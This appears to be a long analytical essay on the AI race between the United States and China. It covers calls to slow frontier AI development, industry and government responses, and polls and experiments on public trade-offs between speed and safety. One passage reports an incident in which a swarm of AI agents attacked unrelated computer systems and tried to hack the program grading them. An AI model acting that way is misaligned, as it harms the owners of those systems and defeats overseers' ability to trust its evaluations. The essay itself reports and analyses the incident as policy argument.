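In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, describes the belief that a country has to give up safety oversight to win the AI race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters warned that without it the United States would lose to China. The ban did not become law. Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that countries are racing, and asks whether deregulation would give them what its supporters promise.

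Abiri argues that AI capabilities spread too quickly for any country to keep a lasting lead, and cites a fall in the gap between the best American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If a lead disappears within months, he says, it makes no sense to give up safety permanently for it. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a lasting lead. But it could also worry someone who wants to slow down, because a country with a lead of only a few months can't pause for long without losing it.

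They also promise faster innovation. Abiri replies that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that environmental standards didn't destroy the car industry but "created Tesla and BYD". That overstates the standards' role, since both companies also had subsidies and cheaper batteries. His stronger evidence is a review of research on environmental rules, which found that their effects on competitiveness were generally small, and his argument requires no more than that.

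The last promised benefit of deregulation is national security. Abiri thinks deregulation would instead make a country less safe at every stage, exposing it first to cyberattacks and disinformation, later to biological weapons, and eventually to AI that nobody can control. His argument is strongest for dangers created by a country's own companies. American rules can stop an American company from releasing a model that would show anyone, including foreign enemies, how to make a pathogen, but they can't stop a Chinese company from releasing one. That would require either an agreement with China or some way to hold Chinese developers back.

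### How far Chinese models trail

Abiri's 2% gap is from early 2025 and comes from a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers. Models that score almost the same there can differ much more on long, difficult tasks. By December 2026, the best Chinese models were some months behind the best public American ones, and American companies had stronger models that they hadn't released.

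The lead over China looks bigger in hardware. *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, though this doesn't count the chips they have been renting in data centres abroad. Chris Hyams, who calls the China argument "a self-serving con", used to run the job site Indeed and now sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI rules.

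An American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to close that route. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to that computing power entirely. If that is right, chip controls could protect the American lead far better than cutting two weeks from a safety test.

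Chinese companies also learn from American models by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. It is unclear how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. Reuters quoted one American official who considered it the main reason and two people familiar with Chinese developers who considered it one factor among several.

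Hyams concludes that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones probably will too. But that would be true only of the part of Chinese progress that comes from copying American companies. If half of it does, and American progress stops for three months, China would gain about six weeks on the United States rather than three months. A long enough pause would still eliminate the American lead.

Trump's government has not consistently acted as though every month counted. It reopened sales of some Nvidia chips to China, and Hyams points out that a government truly afraid of China would not arm it. That complaint doesn't apply to Amodei, who wants tighter chip controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three chip bills that Amodei supports. He agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable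 precautions.

It is also unclear what a country would gain by winning the race. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, when factories, energy, engineers and allies matter too. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh these factors, he sees no reason to assume that Americans would still control it. Those questions bear directly on *e*, because a rival's three-month lead in coding ability would be unwelcome but much less bad than extinction.

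### What Chinese officials have written

In the race model, a team's best choice depends on what it expects the other team to do, so it matters whether Chinese leaders take the dangers seriously. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. On November 3 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system.

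China's existing AI rules deal largely with matters such as deepfakes and children's use of AI, and Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, argued in September that AI threatened party rule and needed more control. Neither is a promise to slow down, since a government can regulate what chatbots say about politics and still build superintelligence as fast as it can.

Still, China's ruling party fears losing power to its own citizens, and it has good reason to fear losing power to AI too. The November statements make it harder to claim that China would certainly ignore any agreement. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is much less than inspection, but it would give officials on both sides some practice in telling each other about accidents.

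### Amodei's plan to slow down

The American argument over the pace of AI development intensified that same month. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the government to build the means to control that pace. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist said that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed, and Anthropic's chief executive then published a plan.

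In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. He nevertheless gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them, in what he calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

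He proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
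3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei says he did not want a pause in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Studying them for such faults, he argues, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. His reasoning is close to Bostrom's case for a late pause, although Amodei wants slower progress rather than a full stop.

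The order of the steps fits the race model well. Evaluators come first because an agreement is of little use if nobody can tell who is breaking it. The third step is the hardest, as Amodei admits.

### Who agreed and who objected

Huamani (2026) collected the responses for the Associated Press in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. He wrote that AI progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and that competition was no excuse for recklessness. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details needed work. He had proposed an industry-funded standards body to test models, like the organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but doubted that officials would know whether a model was ready, and preferred to give competitors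 a week or two to examine it.

Three of Anthropic's main rivals supported slowing down, but each had a different idea of who should check compliance. Musk's idea of having competitors check one another is attractive because they know what to look for and would be motivated to find it. But it would also show every company how capable the others were, which in the race model makes the leader less careful.

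Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected coordination, arguing that each company already had the responsibility, the incentive and the ability to go at a safe pace. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, said market forces were enough and that "we don't need new regulations". Both are right that a company can lose customers, or a lawsuit, if its product does harm. But the table shows that this isn't enough, because each team fully bears the loss if its own AI fails and still cuts safety for fear of losing the race.

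Two days after the essay, reporters asked Donald Trump about it. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his answer that "whoever wins with AI wins". He conceded that guardrails were possible but said that "negative forces" were raising dangers that wouldn't happen. The companies whose call he rejected build most of the models that give the United States its lead over China. Their support for a slowdown weakens the idea that only people ignorant of the competition could want one, though it doesn't prove that a slowdown is wise.

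### Whether the leaders would write rules for themselves

Other critics wanted stricter control of AI but didn't trust Amodei to design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, says every proposal in the plan benefits Anthropic, which was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The plan would require competitors to adopt testing that Anthropic already did. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and then Meta's chief AI scientist, had made the charge more harshly in November 2025, accusing people around Anthropic of frightening the public with dubious studies so that regulation would eliminate models that anyone can download.

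Anthropic also wanted an exemption from antitrust law so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Antitrust law exists because companies that agree to produce less can charge more, and an agreement to improve models more slowly is quite similar. The race model also implies that having fewer competitors would be better, a conclusion that would suit any monopolist.

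The companies' interests differ, however. A slowdown gives the companies behind a chance to catch up, so the leader might lose by it. People who oppose rules have interests too, Huang most plainly, since slower training could mean fewer chip sales. It is more useful to ask what a particular rule would do than whose interests it serves. A law that applied only to the largest developers, as California's does, would not shut out a start-up. An antitrust exemption that let companies share findings about dangerous behaviour, but not discuss prices or release dates, would give them little opportunity to form a cartel. It would also not cover the limits on pace that Amodei wants, so a government would have to set those itself.

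Karpf's objection to the evaluators is harder to answer. By law, bank supervisors work inside banks and can fine them. An evaluator invited by Anthropic has no such power, may earn a fraction of what the company's engineers earn, and may hope to join them. Karpf compares these evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, also reports distrust of evaluators who share funders with the companies they examine. Public funding and a legal right of entry would address much of this. METR's published criticism of Anthropic suggests that invited evaluators can be useful in the meantime.

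### From the accord to the 14-day wait

On September 29, Trump gathered the industry's leaders at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". His AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

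The accord adopted part of Amodei's first step but left out the means of enforcing it. Outside evaluators make it more likely that someone will notice a company cutting corners, but the company will have broken no law. In the race model, a company still gains by cheating under those conditions.

On November 30, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier. He wants the law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

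Anthropic also adopted a small speed limit for itself. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) presents this as a way to slow self-improvement. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic was delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% that morning, so investors apparently didn't expect the delay to do much harm.

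Olle Häggström, who wants AI development to stop rather than slow down, had compared the September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) corrects the lower speed to 85. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerous levels of ability. The waiting periods would then total 12 weeks.

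He is right that 14 days is very little. The six-week delay matters more, since time horizons grow by about 30% in six weeks at the current pace. But even that delay is tolerable compared with an American lead of some months, and it tests Amodei's claim. If Anthropic still has a competitive model in the spring, other companies will find it harder to say that they can't wait six weeks.

### Promises to pause

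From 2023, Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to stop training or releasing models that became too dangerous for its safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued in the revised policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

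This is the race argument, made by a company that accepts the dangers. The model gives it some support, since a team that promises full precautions no matter what can expect its rival to take advantage. But a company could instead promise to pause if its main competitors do, and to let inspectors confirm the pause. This would give competitors a reason to agree, and the company would lose nothing if they refused.

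On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision. By November 24 they had counted more than 1,000 signatures, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so they agreed that Anthropic was inconsistent but not on what it should do instead.

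Amodei's defence is that a leading company can start a "race to the top", in which recruits choose Anthropic for a responsible practice and the companies they turned down hear about it and copy it. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks the benefit doesn't justify the added speed, because by Amodei's own account a company in second place can spread good practices too. OpenAI matched the commitment on outside evaluators within a day, which supports Amodei's argument, but doing so required little sacrifice. A better test is whether anyone will match a six-week delay, which nobody could know by early December.

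### Sharing the gains during a race

The race argument applies to rules that take time away from development, which a public dividend does not do. An American company trains its next model just as fast whether the profits from the last one went to a few shareholders or to everyone.

A tax could affect the race with China if it was large enough to reduce investment. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, or about $1.4 trillion a year. The $6 billion a year that Amodei's 3% levy might raise is less than half a percent of that, too little to plausibly decide the race. A levy a hundred times larger might well slow construction, which would give the argument about China some force.

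Protecting people's jobs directly is a closer case, because a company that can't replace workers with AI earns less from it and has less to invest. Even so, China hasn't given up such protection during the race. Hyams notes that a Chinese court ruled in 2026 that companies may not lay off workers on the ground that AI can replace them.

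## Surveys and choice experiments: which trade-offs people accept

Americans also want their government to protect jobs from AI. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, about eight in ten adults called protecting American workers extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control. Most people also rated economic growth this highly, and about half rated technological innovation this highly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

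People can rate every goal highly without having to choose between them, so their ratings don't show how much growth they would give up to protect a worker's job.

### Polls that make people choose

Some pollsters have asked about speed and safety in the same question. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) describes a Harris poll of this kind, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) describes one by Gallup, and Balara (2025) describes one for Fox News. The newest is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults between September 24 and 27, 2026.

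| Poll | Cautious answer | Fast answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harris poll in Axios, May 2025 | 77%: companies should go slowly and get AI right first time, even if breakthroughs come later | 23%: companies should go quickly, even if they make mistakes |
| Gallup poll in Vigers and Lall, 2025 | 80%: keep rules for safety and data security, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" | 9%: develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules |
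| Fox News poll in Balara, December 2025 | About 80%: develop AI carefully to manage the risks | About 20%: advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 86%: require independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 9%: oppose the requirement |

Few political questions in the United States get answers this lopsided. In the Gallup poll, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to keep the rules. The September 2026 poll followed a summer of AI accidents and Amodei's call to slow down, but recent alarm can't explain its results, because the 2025 results were almost the same. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to lead in technology, so the sponsor's views can't explain Gallup's result either.

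Most respondents also want the United States to lead in AI. In the Gallup poll, 79% thought it important for the country to have more advanced AI than others. In Quinnipiac's, 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, though Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) notes that nobody knows how they would rank that against safety. Change Research asked 1,741 registered voters about this trade-off directly in February 2026. Its *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that they preferred safety rules even if the United States might lose its lead.

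### How wording moves the answers

People who agree to safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" may have different delays in mind. One may picture the two weeks that METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1, and another may picture ten years. None of the four questions in the table mentioned patients who might die waiting for a treatment. A pollster could find out how much delay people accept by asking some about a month, others about a year and the rest about ten years, and seeing where support drops.

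Responses depend even more on the alternative offered. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. The institute, an advocacy group, presented voters with a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, and varied the alternative to the ban. Quinnipiac offered a similar halt as one of four options.

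| Alternative to a halt | Share choosing the halt |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards (AI Policy Institute) | 21% |
| Slowing down, or two other options (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 30% |
| No regulation (AI Policy Institute) | 63% |

Other polls have found support near the top of that range. Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against building superintelligence, found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until developers prove their systems safe. Common Dreams reports that more than two-thirds of voters in a September 2026 poll agreed with a bill in Congress to pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules. Supporters and opponents of a pause can therefore both cite real findings, which range from two-thirds of Americans in favour to only a fifth.

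Most people who choose a halt seem to be rejecting AI without rules. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down, many more than wanted them to stop, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same preference. The AI Policy Institute found that 57% of voters preferred to ban a local data centre when the alternative was to have one with no AI rules. Support for an identically worded ban fell to 38% when the alternative included safety requirements and job protections such as retraining.

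The institute's descriptions of the options probably affected its results too. It described mandatory standards as preventing biological weapons and loss of control, while its "no regulation" option made users responsible for anything illegal they did with AI. 78% chose the standards. Across eight differently worded questions, support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78%. The institute also recruited people who had signed up for online surveys, and its stated margin of error of 4.2 points doesn't account for any difference between them and other voters. These problems could easily move a result by ten points, but they are unlikely to turn a minority into a majority of nearly ten to one.

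### The risk people would take

None of these pollsters asked what chance of extinction people would accept in return for longer lives or higher incomes. The AI Policy Institute came closest, with a survey in which 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. The question included no odds or benefits, so someone who would accept a 2% risk of extinction for a cure for cancer could still agree.

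In a 1997 study, Robert Barsky and his colleagues asked more than 11,000 Americans, mostly in their fifties, to choose between two hypothetical jobs. One guaranteed their income for life, and the other had an even chance of doubling it or cutting it by a third. About three-quarters chose the secure job. That choice implies a curvature of utility above 2. At a curvature of 2, the one-off gamble described earlier is worth taking only if the risk is at most 14%, however rich people become.

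The comparison is rough because losing a third of one's income is far less severe than everyone dying. The job offer also included no extra years of life, which are the reason large risks are acceptable in Bostrom's and Jones's models.

### Income, age and country

Poorer Americans are more pessimistic about AI than richer ones. In an April 2025 survey, 60% of people in households earning over $200,000 expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, while 59% of those in households earning under $50,000 expected more harm than good (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025).

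This may not contradict Bostrom and Jones, who both conclude that the poor have more reason to take risks on AI, because their models mostly assume that everyone shares the gains. Many Americans don't expect that. Dataconomy reports a 2026 YouGov poll for *The Economist* in which 64% doubted that AI's benefits would be widespread and only 8% thought it very likely that everyone would benefit. People who expect the gains to go to others have little reason to accept the risks, so stronger safeguards to ensure the gains are shared might make poorer people more willing to accept rapid AI progress.

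Surveys conflict on whether older or younger people are more cautious about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. In the Fox News poll, voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to want a slower pace. Fox's question presented speed as a way to stay ahead of China, which may have appealed more to older voters. Only the Fox result fits Bostrom's conclusion that older people should be in more of a hurry. Gallup (2026) found that the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% in a year.

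People in some poorer countries are much more positive about AI than Americans are. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 80% of Indonesians thought products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. But national income doesn't explain all such differences. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, about half of Brazilians and Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with only 16% of people in South Korea, which is far richer than Brazil.

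Neither survey asked people to choose between speed and safety, and neither included any country that the World Bank classes as low-income. In poorer countries, online surveys such as Ipsos's also mostly reach better-educated people who live in cities. So it is unclear whether the world's poorest people want faster AI, and some of them have barely heard of it. In Pew's survey, 12% of Kenyans had heard a lot about AI, compared with around half of Americans.

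### Choosing without knowing your position

People's answers to polls reflect both their own interests and their sense of fairness. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running day and night on the interstate. He might answer differently if he didn't know whether he was a truck driver or a shareholder in the company that made them. Researchers have tried to imitate Rawls's veil of ignorance, which removes this knowledge.

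*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 2,508 people in Britain, recruited online. Most of the researchers worked at DeepMind, including Gabriel, who had extended Rawls's theory to AI. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees on a computer, and earned a bonus for every tree. Some fields had more trees than others. The participant chose one of two rules for an AI assistant, which would either collect as many trees as possible by working in the richest fields or help the most disadvantaged players. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, while others found out afterwards.

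Most people who didn't know their field told the AI to help the worst-off, and they did so more often than people who knew. In the first study, with 239 people, their odds of doing so were 9.3 times as high (plausible range 2.7 to 37.6). In two larger studies, with about 890 people each, the odds were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. If half the people who knew their field had chosen to help the worst-off, odds 2.6 times as high would mean that about 72% of the others did.

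The researchers then gave everyone a new field and asked again. In one of the larger studies, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off would now earn more under the other rule. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen without knowing their field kept their rule, compared with 30% of those who had known. People may therefore stand by a choice made without knowing their field, even against their own interests, though the second choice was hypothetical and they lost nothing by it.

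Weidinger and colleagues think that people behind the veil were motivated mainly by fairness rather than fear of getting a bad field. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in what they chose, and their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5%. But people explained their choices afterward, when those who had helped "the most disadvantaged" could easily call that fair. In another study, the researchers told participants that the other three players were bots. The veil still made people more likely to help the worst-off, even though there was nobody else to be fair to.

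The wording also mattered here. When the researchers called the rules "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only bar charts of the results, they no longer detected an effect of the veil. With just 235 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect, but part of the preference for helping the worst-off may come from hearing them described as disadvantaged.

### Groups that chose a guaranteed minimum

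Weidinger and colleagues offered only two rules, so a participant who wanted a decent minimum for everyone and as much as possible beyond it had no way to ask for that. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, had offered such a rule in earlier experiments with students in Canada, the United States and Poland. Groups of five could choose among four ways to distribute income:

- make the lowest income as high as possible, as the difference principle requires;
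- make the average income as high as possible;
- make the average as high as possible while guaranteeing everyone a minimum;
- make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between top and bottom.

The groups usually talked for about 25 minutes and voted by secret ballot. In most versions, each student then received a random place in an income distribution that fitted the group's rule, and a small payment based on that place.

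Of the 81 groups that chose a rule, about 78% chose the guaranteed minimum. Ten chose the highest average, the rule Harsanyi had predicted, and only one chose the difference principle. These totals include versions Frohlich and Oppenheimer ran with larger gains and losses, and one that didn't mention justice, so none of these changes can have made the difference principle popular.

The students wanted to protect people from hardship without limiting success. One hoped to get rich but would have been uncomfortable knowing that others were going hungry. Many worried that a high minimum income would discourage work. Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher R. M. Hare, who compared a minimum to fire insurance. People insure a house because losing it would be a calamity, but they don't spend all their money making the worst outcome as good as possible.

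The minimum they chose was low. At the three North American universities it averaged between $10,300 and $11,300 a year, slightly above the researchers' $10,000 poverty line. The Polish groups averaged $19,700. University students can expect to earn more than most people, and one participant planned to make "a hell of a lot of money" after fifty. People who had been poor might have set the minimum higher.

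Someone can therefore support a guaranteed minimum without supporting the difference principle, and the two can favour different AI policies. In the earlier example, Fast with a transfer to the poorest gave the three groups 12, 60 and 380, while Shared gave them 16, 55 and 250. With a minimum of 12, most students would pick Fast with a transfer under their rule, because its average is about 151 compared with 107 for Shared. Rawls would pick Shared. Voters who think like these students would probably support unemployment benefits or an income floor, but they might oppose a dividend that kept rising until it did as much as possible for the poorest.

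An income floor also has to keep up with growth, or its recipients will fall further behind everyone else as AI makes the country richer. Two groups in Maryland dealt with this by tying their floor to average income.

Polls on AI are rarely this specific. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports that 66% of 3,152 adults supported on-the-job training in AI skills. Training might help a clerk keep up with new software, but a legislature can't use that result to decide how much income to guarantee a clerk whom nobody will hire.

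### What a majority can justify

Frohlich and Oppenheimer think their results have moral weight. They argue that one philosopher cannot foresee how people with different lives would balance one another's claims, so it is better to have such people decide together under conditions that make them impartial. They note that Polish and North American students differed in their attitudes and finances but chose much the same rules. That is some evidence that the choice doesn't simply reflect one culture. But the students knew they would go home with a few dollars whatever they decided, so they were not choosing the terms of their lives. People can also agree unanimously on something unfair. Weidinger and colleagues make the weaker claim that such experiments can inform a moral question without settling it.

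Public opinion is better evidence about values than about facts. A large enough poll could establish how many months of delay people would accept to avoid a given risk, but not how large the risk is. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. If the experts who study AI had shown how large that danger is, the share of people concerned would be no reason to revise their estimate, whether that share was 73% or 25%.

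Public support matters more to the argument about consent. An official can't plausibly claim that Americans have accepted a risk for the sake of speed when 86% of them want safety standards that might slow AI down. Their survey answers aren't consent to a long delay either, because nobody told respondents how long it would last or what they would lose. Even a well-informed American majority could not consent on behalf of people in other countries, who would bear the risk without a vote.
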